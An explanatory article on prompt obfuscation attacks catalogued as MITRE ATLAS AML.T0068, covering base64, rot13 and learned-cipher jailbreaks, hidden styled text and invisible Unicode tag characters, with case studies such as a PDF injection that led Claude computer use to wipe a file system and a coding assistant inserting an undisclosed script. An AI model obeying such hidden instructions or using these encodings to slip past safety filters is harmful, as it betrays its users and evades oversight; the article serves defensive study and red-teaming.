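# Prompt obfuscation attacks on large language models (MITRE ATLAS AML.T0068)

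## What prompt obfuscation is and how MITRE ATLAS defines it

Prompt obfuscation means disguising an instruction to a large language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which takes in text and produces text) so that a filter or a person misses it while the model can still read it. The disguise can be white lettering on a white page, a sentence rewritten as a string of apparent gibberish, or characters that no screen displays. Some people do this because they want a model's help with something its developer has forbidden, and a filter stands in the way. Others plant an instruction in an email or web page for somebody else's AI assistant to find, and would rather that the somebody else not see it. (The phrase also has an unrelated, defensive use: Pape, Mavali and colleagues, in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, mean by it a way to protect a developer's own standing instructions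 from theft.)

The usual reference for the attack is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer systems. According to MITRE, the material comes from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. ATLAS sorts this material by tactic and technique. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of reaching it. Each case study goes through one incident or exercise step by step, labelling each step with a tactic and a technique. Where MITRE knows of a countermeasure to a technique, it links the countermeasure to that technique as a mitigation.

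Prompt obfuscation is technique AML.T0068 in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that is growing fast. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), and by July 2026 it had 16 tactics. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credited a single industry project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies.

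### What the entry covers

In its definition, MITRE (2026) describes adversaries who hide "prompt injections or retrieval content" from humans, guardrails, or other detection mechanisms. Retrieval content is material that a system looks up and gives to the model along with the user's question, as when a company chatbot searches the company's documents before answering. A guardrail is a check outside the model that screens its inputs or outputs, such as a list of banned words or a trained classifier. "Other detection mechanisms" would presumably include email security scanners.

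MITRE then gives three ways to disguise an instruction. The first changes how text appears on screen, using tiny type, type in the same colour as the background, or HTML elements that the browser does not draw. The second puts the instruction outside the visible text, such as in the pixels of an image or a file's metadata (the EXIF fields that a camera writes into a photograph, or the ID3 tags that hold a song's title and artist). The third encodes the text, and MITRE's examples are base64 and rot13.

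The ATLAS definition doesn't mention invisible Unicode. Unicode is the standard that assigns every character a code number, and some of its characters have no visible form, so they can be used to hide text. ATLAS does contain a case of this kind, the Rules File Backdoor (AML.CS0041), in which researchers used invisible characters to conceal instructions in a coding assistant's configuration file. The definition also doesn't mention foreign languages, although MITRE's advice on testing against AML.T0068 includes multilingual instructions. The definition introduces its families of techniques with "may include", so they are best taken as examples, and a defender who used them as a checklist would miss a fairly wide range of attacks.

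AML.T0068 also has no sub-techniques, so the same label covers white text in an email, which a person can't see, and a base64 string typed into a chat window, which an automated filter may not recognize.

### One input, several readers

All of these disguises work because several people or systems process one input, and they either receive different versions of it or differ in what they can decode.

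Take an email. The person gets a picture, produced after the mail program has applied colours, sizes and layout. A keyword filter gets a string of characters and searches it for matches. The model gets tokens, the units (often a word or part of one) into which software splits text before the model processes it, and the font colour normally gets lost on the way. White text on a white background is therefore invisible to the person and perfectly ordinary to the model. (Against a model that works from screenshots the trick fails, since text in exactly the background colour leaves nothing in the image.)

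An encoding rewrites text using a public rule that can be reversed without a secret. Everyone can receive the same encoded characters, but they may differ in whether they decode them. A cipher replaces letters or symbols using a rule that a reader must know or work out to recover the text. Rot13 is a borderline case because it is a very old substitution cipher whose rule everyone knows. MITRE counts it as an encoding.

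The harmless message "meet at noon" shows what each reader has to decode. Base64 encodes text three characters at a time. Each character occupies eight bits, so three characters occupy 24. Base64 splits these into four groups of six bits and replaces each group with a symbol from a table of 64. For the first three letters, "mee", the groups have the values 27, 22, 21 and 37, which correspond to "bWVl" in the table. The whole message becomes "bWVldCBhdCBub29u".

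A filter therefore cannot catch encoded words just by adding the base64 form of each banned word to its list. The word "noon" by itself is "bm9vbg==" in base64, but no part of the longer string matches this, because in the message the word starts at a different point in the three-character cycle. The filter would need a form of each word for each of the three possible starting points, or, better, it could decode the string first.

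Rot13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "meet at noon" becomes "zrrg ng abba". The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying rot13 again restores the original. Spaces and word lengths stay the same, and a person who likes puzzles could decode the message on paper.

Tag characters are a range of Unicode, U+E0000 to U+E007F, most of which mirror ordinary keyboard characters but do not appear on screen. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to a letter's code number gives the matching tag character, so "m", which is 6D, becomes E006D. "Meet at noon" becomes twelve characters that take up space in the file but are invisible to the reader.

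| Version | What a person sees | A plain keyword filter looking for "noon" | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | meet at noon | Finds it | Reads it |
| Base64 | bWVldCBhdCBub29u | Misses it unless it decodes first | Can usually decode it |
| Rot13 | zrrg ng abba | Misses it unless it decodes first | Can often decode it |
| Tag characters | Nothing | Misses it unless it converts the characters back | Can read it in some cases, if the application has not removed the characters |

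Base64 can hide a prompt's meaning from a person who only glances at it, but anyone who recognises the encoding can read the text in seconds with a free decoder. MITRE says only that encoded text "may not be as easily identifiable as malicious" to a human who is checking. Tag characters are harder for a person to catch because they give no reason to investigate.

### How it differs from injection and jailbreaking

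People often confuse prompt injection, jailbreaks and prompt obfuscation. A prompt injection is an instruction that makes a model depart from its developer's or user's intent. The attacker can type it in as a user (direct injection) or place it in material the model reads, such as an email or web page (indirect injection). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safety training should make it refuse. Obfuscation is a way to conceal either one.

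Suppose an email contains a line in white type telling an AI assistant to add "meet at noon" to its summary. The white type makes the recipient less likely to notice the line, but it probably doesn't affect whether the assistant obeys it. An assistant that only summarises emails and never obeys them won't follow the line in any colour, and one that does follow it would probably have done so in black type too. MITRE's *Indirect*, the definition of indirect injection, likewise treats concealment as an optional part of the attack. MITRE's case studies also keep the parts separate. For a demonstration against Claude's computer-use feature, MITRE logs the injection, the jailbreak wording and the encoded command as distinct steps under distinct techniques.

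Prompt obfuscation overlaps with jailbreaking (AML.T0054). MITRE's jailbreak entry lists nine common strategies, including "obfuscation and transformation", with base64, translation and euphemism as examples. A forbidden request sent in base64 could therefore fall under AML.T0054, AML.T0068 or both. Disguised output falls outside AML.T0068, whose definition concerns inputs. When researchers got Claude to print a secret access key without its identifying prefix, so that a scanner failed to recognise it, MITRE classified the step as data leakage.

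### Dates and rating

MITRE created the entry on 12 March 2025, along with a dozen other techniques, several of which involve tampering with the documents a model retrieves. This probably explains why the definition includes "retrieval content". The entry was last modified on 27 May 2026, but nearly every technique in the file has that date, so it is weak evidence that this one changed. The July 2026 release appears to be the newest as of early December, even though Cunningham and Dotter reported in May that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases.

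ATLAS lists AML.T0068 under the tactic Defense Evasion, which it defines as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. The technique fits that definition imperfectly, because its entry puts humans first among those from whom an attacker hides a prompt. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its own Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April. ATLAS still had the old category in July.

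MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated". The rating comes from a scale that MITRE introduced in September 2025 to record how much evidence lies behind each technique:

- "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

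Prompt injection and jailbreaking are rated "Realized" in the July data, while obfuscation and indirect injection on its own are rated "Demonstrated". The scale measures the evidence behind an entry, which depends partly on which entry MITRE chooses for a given incident. A "Demonstrated" rating therefore doesn't mean that no criminal has ever hidden a prompt.

The group Storm-2139 used stolen credentials to sell access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and its customers generated abusive images of celebrities. Microsoft reported that the actors got past content filters by reworking blocked prompts, using methods that included altered wording and technical notation. At least some of this real-world incident looks a lot like obfuscation, but MITRE filed the filter bypass under jailbreaking and linked nothing in the case to AML.T0068. Such a link could have supported a higher rating.

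### The linked cases and mitigations

The case studies MITRE links to AML.T0068 include the Claude computer-use demonstration (AML.CS0046) and four others that show how broadly MITRE applies the label. Researchers carried out all five, which fits the rating.

AML.CS0045 concerns Cursor, an AI code editor. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that copies ATLAS data, dates the exercise to 24 June 2025 and attributes it to Backslash Security. The researchers hid a prompt in the title tag of a web page, and Cursor read it when a user asked for the page's contents. They also base64-encoded the command they wanted Cursor to run. Cursor asks its user before it runs a command, so the base64 had to get past a person looking at the approval request.

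Case study AML.CS0066 is the closest to a textbook example of prompt obfuscation. Researchers hid instructions in an email or document using white-on-white text or microscopic type, and ChatGPT processed them when the user later made an ordinary request, such as summarizing the inbox.

AML.CS0059 is a more unusual case. The researchers emailed a user of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and phrased the malicious prompt as benign business text. MITRE describes no encoding or invisible type for this step. The recipient could have read every word, and the dull wording disguised the instruction. This still fits the general idea of obfuscation, since a person misses the instruction and the model doesn't, but it belongs to none of the three families, and decoding would not help defend against it.

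In AML.CS0061, researchers used the web versions of Grok and Copilot as a relay between a compromised computer and a server they controlled. When the models' safeguards blocked some prompts, the researchers encoded or encrypted the data in those prompts into random-looking blocks. A model ordinarily cannot read encrypted data without the key, but it may not have needed to here, since it was only relaying the data. The case therefore only loosely fits the usual definition of prompt obfuscation, under which the model can read what the filter misses.

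MITRE links at least two mitigations to the technique. One is a guardrail that decodes an input and normalises it (converts its text to a standard form, for example by deleting invisible characters) before inspecting it. The other is adversarial testing with encoded, visually hidden, multilingual and multimodal instructions, using each successful bypass to improve the filter. Both links appear to be recent, because the copy of the entry that PromptRiskDB stored in May 2026 had no linked mitigations.

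## Encoded and enciphered requests, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted a jailbreak for GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that involved writing to it in Morse code. Base64 sometimes worked too. This was odd because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse the same requests in English, and a model that understands an encoded request well enough to answer it should also be able to refuse it.

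### Why safety training misses some encoded requests

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed what is still the usual explanation of why these attacks work. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that contains a fair amount of base64, so a large enough model learns to read base64 without being deliberately taught. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, probably almost all of them in ordinary language. The model can therefore be able to follow an instruction in base64 without ever having practised refusing one. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, because the model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training doesn't cover.

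(They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Many jailbreaks exploit both.)

They tested the idea on GPT-4, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all now several generations old. The main test set had 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. These were hard tests because the companies had used such examples in safety training. The researchers checked the three strongest attacks on a second set of 317 requests written by GPT-4. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack, even if it was inaccurate.

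When the researchers encoded the 32 requests in base64 and asked for replies in base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of them (11 requests) and Claude answered 38% (12 requests), a difference too small to be meaningful. In plain English, GPT-4 answered 3% and Claude 0%. Combining base64 with other tricks worked much better, and GPT-4 answered 94% of the requests when the best combination was used.

The results fit mismatched generalisation but suggest that the mismatch is a matter of degree. GPT-4 refused 66% of the base64 requests, so its safety training carried over to base64 more often than not. When the researchers encoded only the request and let the model reply in English, GPT-4 answered 9% and Claude answered none. Wei and colleagues infer that the words a model has already written affect whether it goes on to refuse. They note that their evidence is indirect because outsiders can't inspect the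 training data of GPT-4 or Claude.

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the 32 base64 requests because it couldn't follow instructions in base64, not because of its safety training. About 91% of its replies were unclear, and it also failed on a harmless base64 prompt that the researchers had included as a check. GPT-4 had similar trouble with rot13, where 62% of its replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to handle rot13.

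"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) concluded that making models larger won't close the gap between their capabilities and their safety training, and may widen it, because safety training has to cover every new skill. The paper argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition it calls safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers may struggle too.

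A guard model as capable as the model it protects may not be enough to stop enciphered requests. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with such requests while another copy of the model screened its inputs and outputs. Without screening, at least one attempt got a harmful answer for about 74% of requests. Screening lowered this attack success rate by only 10 percentage points.

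### CipherChat and the codes a model already knows

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tried a wider range of codes with a test framework called CipherChat. In English they used ASCII (the standard numbering of keyboard characters), Morse code, the Atbash cipher (which reverses the alphabet) and a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places, so that "meet at noon" becomes "phhw dw qrrq". In Chinese they used four standard character encodings. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 requests from each of 11 safety domains, such as crime, insults, privacy and mental health.

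ASCII was the most effective of the English codes. Averaged over the domains, it produced unsafe replies 23.7% of the time from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% of the time from GPT-4. The best Chinese encoding gave 17.4% and 45.2%. (GPT-4 did the grading. Human checks on the crime questions found it about 96% accurate.)

Much of the gap between the models comes from how well they understand the encoded prompts. In a sample of the crime questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a natural and relevant reply to 48% of the ASCII prompts and to none in Morse code or the Caesar cipher. GPT-4 did so for 100% of the ASCII prompts, 86% of the Morse prompts and 94% of the Caesar prompts.

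The ciphers explain only part of CipherChat's effect. Its prompts also contained a few enciphered examples of harmful answers. When Yuan and colleagues replaced these with harmless examples, GPT-4's unsafe rate on the crime questions fell from 68.3% to 2.0% for ASCII, and from 73.4% to 25.6% for Caesar. With harmful examples in plain English and no cipher, the rate was 1.0%. For ASCII at least, the attack needed both the encoding and the harmful examples.

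One variant used no cipher. The prompt told the model that the conversation was in code, but was itself written entirely in ordinary English. When it included harmful examples, 70.9% of GPT-4's replies to the crime questions were unsafe. A filter could have read the entire prompt, so this jailbreak involved no obfuscation. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models have a "secret cipher" of their own, which the prompt brings out. A simpler possibility is that mentioning codes makes the conversation unlike anything in safety training. In that case, some of the effect of the real ciphers may have the same cause.

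Models that could read a code did not always give unsafe answers. Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII prompts, and none of its replies were unsafe.

Yuan and colleagues also invented ciphers by scrambling the alphabet at random and by substituting Chinese characters for one another. These didn't work, even when the prompt included more than ten examples. The researchers concluded that models could use only ciphers that had appeared in their pretraining data, which implied that defenders had a limited list of codes to worry about.

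### Decoding skill and unsafe replies

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, measured decoding separately from safety. They first gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash harmless sentences in ten ciphers. The models decoded 44.69% of the sentences in common ciphers such as base64 and rot13, 24.58% in uncommon ones such as words spelled backwards, and 16.25% in novel ones. Their accuracy was markedly lower when the hidden text was random characters instead of English, so part of their success came from guessing what a sentence was likely to say.

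The researchers then gave four models 50 harmful requests, each with an added sentence encouraging the model to comply. The table shows some of the results. The first figure in each cell is the share of requests the model decoded, and the second is the share of replies that were unsafe.

| Disguise | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a, 0% | n/a, 8% | n/a, 48% | n/a, 66% |
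| Base64 | 100%, 10% | 86%, 46% | 78%, 44% | 0%, 16% |
| Rot13 | 98%, 24% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 28% | 0%, 6% |
| Word substitution | 98%, 40% | 92%, 66% | 82%, 54% | 90%, 88% |

GPT-4o decoded every base64 request but gave unsafe replies to only 10% of them. Handa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had added common encodings to their safety training. The rot13 figure also shows that GPT-4o already had the skill Wei and colleagues had tentatively expected of GPT-5.

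Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe replies to 66% of the requests in plain English but only 16% in base64. Base64 made the attack less effective because the model already answered most of the requests in plain English and could not interpret the encoded versions. An encoding or cipher helps an attacker only if the model can decode it and would have refused the plain request.

Word substitution, one of the novel ciphers, replaces some words with others and supplies the key. It was the most effective single cipher on both Llama models and tied for first with reversed words on GPT-4o and Gemini. So a cipher could work without having appeared in pretraining, provided it was easy enough to follow. In a later revision of their paper, Yuan and colleagues accepted this and narrowed their conclusion to ciphers that work letter by letter.

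When the researchers stacked one cipher on top of another, GPT-4o's highest rate rose from 40% to 78%, while the highest rate for each of the other three models fell. GPT-4o was the only one that could reliably decode the result. This is probably the clearest evidence in the study that skill at decoding can expose a model to attack. But skill wasn't the only thing that mattered. Where two models decoded a cipher about equally well, the bigger one tended to be safer, as with GPT-4o and Gemini on word substitution. (The sizes of both are guesses, since neither company has published them.)

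Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. Gemini decoded 8% of the requests with reversed words but gave unsafe replies to 66%. Handa and colleagues explain that a model can often work out the meaning of a partly decoded sentence. Their use of a small model, GPT-4o mini, to grade the replies may also have affected the figures. Huang and colleagues found that automatic grading alone labelled many harmless replies as harmful, and had people check the results.

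### An encoded command in a PDF

In October 2024, an indirect prompt injection against an agent (a model that can act through tools) also used encoding. Anthropic had just released a test version of computer use, a feature that lets Claude look at screenshots, operate the mouse and keyboard, and run commands. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes a demonstration in which the security company HiddenLayer planted an instruction in a PDF file, telling Claude to run a command that deletes all the files on the system. The user asked Claude to open the file and carry out the set-up steps in it.

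Claude recognised the plain command as dangerous and stopped. Martin then encoded the command with base64 and rot13 and included instructions for decoding it, but Claude still hesitated to run an obfuscated command. So Martin also added a false statement that the machine was a virtual environment for security testing, where dangerous commands were acceptable. With both changes, Claude ran the command and wiped the file system.

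According to MITRE ATLAS, the false statement overcame Claude's reluctance to run an obfuscated command. Martin doesn't report trying that statement with the plain command, so it's unclear from this case how much the encoding contributed. One successful demonstration also isn't enough to estimate how often the attack would have worked. HiddenLayer also sells software for detecting such attacks.

Still, the case shows a use of encoding that the chatbot studies don't. A chatbot has to understand a harmful question to give a useful answer, but an agent can run an encoded command without understanding it, because the computer can do the decoding. By Martin's account, the encoding kept Claude from knowing what the command would do, so it hid the command's effect from the model as well as from any person or filter in between. An agent that refuses to run commands it can't read is therefore safer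 than one that refuses only those it recognises as harmful.

### Ciphers that a model learns on the spot

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) taught GPT-4 an unfamiliar cipher through fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The resulting model followed harmful instructions in that cipher 99% of the time. Rivasseau (2026) found in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that some newer models can learn an unfamiliar cipher within a conversation, and that their refusals weaken or disappear when they use it.

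If models can learn new ciphers as they go, defenders no longer have a limited list of ciphers to train against. Rearranging the English alphabet gives about 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitution ciphers, too many to train a classifier on harmful requests in each one.

Rivasseau also tried older and smaller models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They started to comply rather than refuse, but within a few words they were producing gibberish or vague fragments, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed with base64 three years earlier. Nothing in this test suggests that their safety training was better than that of the newer models. They were protected because they couldn't do the task, while the newer models were exposed because they were capable enough to do it.

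Rivasseau presents this as a new kind of attack on commercial models, but in October 2024 Huang and colleagues had already taught models random ciphers within a conversation. Across five models, they got harmful answers to between 59% and 86% of 320 requests, making up to 40 attempts per request. Their targets included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both older than the models that gave Rivasseau gibberish. So whether a model can learn a cipher depends partly on how difficult the cipher is and how many times the attacker tries.

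Huang and colleagues could adjust the cipher's difficulty, and for most of the models they examined, the attack worked best at intermediate difficulty. Models refused requests when the cipher was too easy and became incoherent when it was too hard, though more capable models could handle harder ciphers. The researchers also reported that the stronger model in each family was more vulnerable, but not all of their main results fit this pattern. The attack succeeded on 59% of requests to GPT-4o and 64% of requests to the smaller GPT-4o mini.

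They attribute the pattern to what they call computational overload. A model that has to translate, compose an answer and notice harmful content at once may do each worse, and its scores on an ordinary multiple-choice exam did fall steadily as the cipher got harder. Under the rival explanation, mismatched generalisation, the cause is the unfamiliarity of the input rather than the effort of reading it. The two are hard to tell apart because a harder cipher usually also looks less like anything in safety training. Overload seems a poor explanation for base64 attacks on GPT-4, which read the encoding without much trouble. Both could contribute when a model has only just learned a cipher. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses mismatched generalisation to explain why combinations of attacks can succeed where each one alone fails.

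Rivasseau's results support the general point about capability better than they support any particular success rate. Each rate rests on five samples. The attack succeeded five times out of five on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but an attack that works only 55% of the time would do that about once in twenty tries. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it succeeded four times out of five, with answers that were short on detail and often broke off. GPT-5.5 gave in once in five attempts, and otherwise tended to refuse in the cipher, which means that some of its safety training had carried over to a code it had only just learned. (Adding a second, well-known jailbreak raised the figure to five out of five.)

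Transcription errors were also frequent. A misspelled sentence is usually still readable, but code with a few wrong characters may not run. Ciphers have had this drawback for some time. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and less common languages got past refusals more often than they produced useful harmful answers, probably because the disguise lowered the quality of the reply. It warned that these attacks could become a greater threat as models improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which covers 28 jailbreaks including several encodings, reports that the loss of quality is smaller in more capable models.

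A further limit is that Rivasseau switched off the models' reasoning, the working-out that many recent models do before they answer. With reasoning on, the models first decoded the request into plain English, and their safety training then worked. This fits mismatched generalisation rather well, since safety training covers plain English requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, returns an error if a developer tries to turn reasoning off, and Rivasseau expects it to resist the attack in its present form. However, requiring a model to reason does not help a separate filter that sees only the enciphered text, and Rivasseau warns that such filters may still let the request through.

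## Hidden and invisible text, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a base64 string, hidden text gives a person no visible sign that something is there. The simplest way to hide text is with the standard formatting features of web pages and emails. A well-known early case dates from the first weeks of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023.

Bing Chat ran in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and could read the page open in the current tab if the user allowed it. Kai Greshake and other researchers put an instruction on a web page in ordinary text at font size zero. Greshake said the user only had to chat with Bing while the page was open, without asking about it. Bing then tried to get personal information out of the user for the attacker, using a pirate accent that the attack didn't require. Greshake told Motherboard that Bing inserted some of the tab's content when the sidebar conversation began. Willison, in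 *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, called feeding chatbots arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

### Why a model receives words that a page never shows

A web page or formatted email is a text file in which tags surround the words and style rules control how they look. Suppose the file contains "meet at noon" inside a tag that sets the font size to zero. A browser applies that rule and doesn't display the words. Software that extracts text for a language model often removes the tags and style rules without applying them and keeps the words. The extracted text then includes "meet at noon" with nothing to show that it was hidden.

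An extractor could check for suspicious styles first, but there are many ways to hide text, such as matching the background colour or moving the words off the edge of the screen. Hidden text is also often harmless. Many newsletters contain a hidden line that appears only in the inbox preview. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that hidden text is common in malicious email, mostly as padding to confuse spam filters.

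In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney measured the effect of hidden text on an email summariser, in work for the security company Forcepoint. He built an Outlook add-in that passed each email to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a short instruction to summarise it. He sent two versions of an invoice email that looked almost identical in Outlook. One contained an extra passage in white, size-zero type, with false payment details and an instruction not to mention the passage. The recipient of that version saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009. The hidden passage accounts for exactly the 472-character difference, so the model apparently received the text without its styling.

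Gibney decided in advance what would count as success and ran each version ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email gave the real deadline, while all ten of the altered email gave the false date and an amount more than five times the real one. None indicated that the altered email contradicted itself. The only visible sign of the change was extra blank space above the sign-off.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than ten successes would usually be, because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero. The ten runs were therefore closer to one run repeated than to ten separate trials. He used one email and one model, and deliberately left out all the usual safeguards. He also didn't try the same passage in visible type, so the test can't separate the effect of hiding it from the effect of its wording. The test does show that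 someone reading a summary has few clues when the model has followed the wrong text.

Commercial products have also been vulnerable to hidden text. Fox News reported that Marco Figueroa, working with Mozilla's 0Din security programme, used white, size-zero text to make Google's Gemini add fake security alerts to its email summaries. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) discusses an attack in which a researcher named Bargury shared a document through Google Drive. The document looked like a company's policy on meetings but contained 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT in white, size-one type.

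### Characters with no visible form

Text hidden by styling reappears if someone pastes it into a plain text box, but tag characters stay hidden because the characters themselves are invisible.

The Unicode Consortium created tag characters to label the language of a passage. The labels were meant for software, so readers had no need to see them. According to TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, Unicode later abandoned the idea, and a second plan to use the characters for regional flags mostly failed too. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales survive. The Welsh flag combines a black flag, tag characters that spell "gbwls" and a closing tag. The official rule is still to display nothing for a tag character. A commenter on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) argued that it would be safer to show them as gibberish.

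A language model can sometimes read invisible tag characters because it processes the encoded text, not its appearance on a screen. Computers usually store Unicode text as UTF-8, which gives each tag character four bytes. The first three bytes are the same for every letter, and the fourth follows the alphabet, so in hexadecimal "m" ends in AD and "n" in AE. A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, often falls back on a character's bytes when it has no token for the whole character. The model then receives something close to a simple substitution cipher with three bytes of padding before each letter. "Meet at noon" takes up 48 bytes, of which 12 carry the message.

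In January 2024 the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow an instruction written in invisible Unicode tag characters at the end of pasted text. A user could therefore trigger an attack by copying a passage from a website and asking a chatbot about it. The technique soon became known as ASCII smuggling.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Rules File Backdoor

Tag characters can also carry information out of a system. In August 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work email and files. An attacker's email or document could contain an injection that made Copilot look up other messages and encode what it found as tag characters inside a link. The link looked normal, but clicking it sent the hidden data to the attacker's server.

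Rehberger had reported the problem to Microsoft early in 2024, and by the time he published, his attacks no longer worked. Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying that kind of link, though he couldn't tell exactly what Microsoft had changed. If that was the fix, it kept data from leaving through those links but didn't necessarily stop Copilot from reading or writing tag characters. The invisible text in these attacks was in the model's output, which the ATLAS definition doesn't cover.

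In March 2025, the company Pillar Security published the Rules File Backdoor, an attack on coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. These assistants can read a rules file, in which a team sets out how it wants its code written. Programmers often share these files or copy them from public projects. Pillar added instructions in invisible characters to an ordinary-looking rules file. When a programmer asked for a simple web page, the assistant included a script from an outside site and did not mention it in its reply.

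Cursor's makers told Pillar that users were responsible for this risk, and did not change their position after Pillar sent more details. GitHub also said at first that users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions, but in May 2025 it began showing a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The companies' first response was partly reasonable, because the added script was visible in the finished code. But a programmer who read the rules file carefully would have found nothing wrong with it. GitHub's warning addresses that problem, at least for people who view the file on its website.

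Programmers faced a related problem before coding assistants were common. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* used characters that control text direction to hide vulnerabilities in source code. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, now lists the general method as "Invisible Unicode" under *Obfuscated Files or Information*.

### How often models follow invisible instructions

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tried to measure how often models read and follow invisible text, which single demonstrations can't show. Models were asked 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The instructions were harmless, so the results don't show whether a model would do something dangerous if invisible text told it to.

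Graves used two encodings, tag characters and zero-width binary. Zero-width binary writes each letter or space as eight binary digits, with one invisible character for 0 and another for 1. "Meet at noon" takes 12 tag characters, or 96 characters in zero-width binary.

The models also got different amounts of help. In one version, they got no hint. In a second, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) named the invisible characters and mentioned a hidden instruction. In a third, it gave the full decoding rules. A fourth also gave the full rules but worded the hidden instruction as an order to ignore everything before it. Including a control with no hidden text, there were 270 test cases. Graves ran them at least three times on each of five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs.

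The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over both encodings and all four levels of help.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool makes such a difference because a model can use it to decode tag characters with a line or two of code. Without it, the model has to work out the letters from its tokens. As with ciphers, models that were better at decoding the text were more vulnerable.

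These averages are a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker could achieve, because three of the four levels of help told the model there was something to decode. Without hints or the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. The highest rates, from 69% to 100%, occurred only with decoding hints.

Someone who plants text in an email or web page can't normally write the system prompt. Graves points out that an attacker might get hints in by other routes, such as the description of a tool they supply, but an attacker who can write there may have less need for invisible text. Still, even a success rate of a few percent could be useful to someone who sends thousands of emails.

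The most effective encoding depended on the company that made the model. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the tag instructions and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects that the companies' different tokenisers and training data explain this, but didn't test it. An attacker could include both encodings in the same text.

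The effect of the more aggressive wording is harder to judge. Compared with plain wording, it lowered Claude Opus 4's compliance rate from 32.0% to 23.9% but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 43.7% to 59.6%. However, the plain-wording figures appear to include runs without hints, while the aggressive version always included full decoding rules. Sonnet's increase may therefore come from the extra help, and the wording itself probably reduced Opus's compliance by more than the measured 8.1 percentage points.

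The automatic grading, which looked for particular words, was also fairly crude. In the control runs it marked only 62% to 90% of trivia answers as correct, partly because it mishandled long replies. Since Graves collected these results, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Their greater skill at decoding could make them more vulnerable, but better training against injections could make them less so. The rates in the table don't show which effect is larger.

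### Hidden text in real attacks

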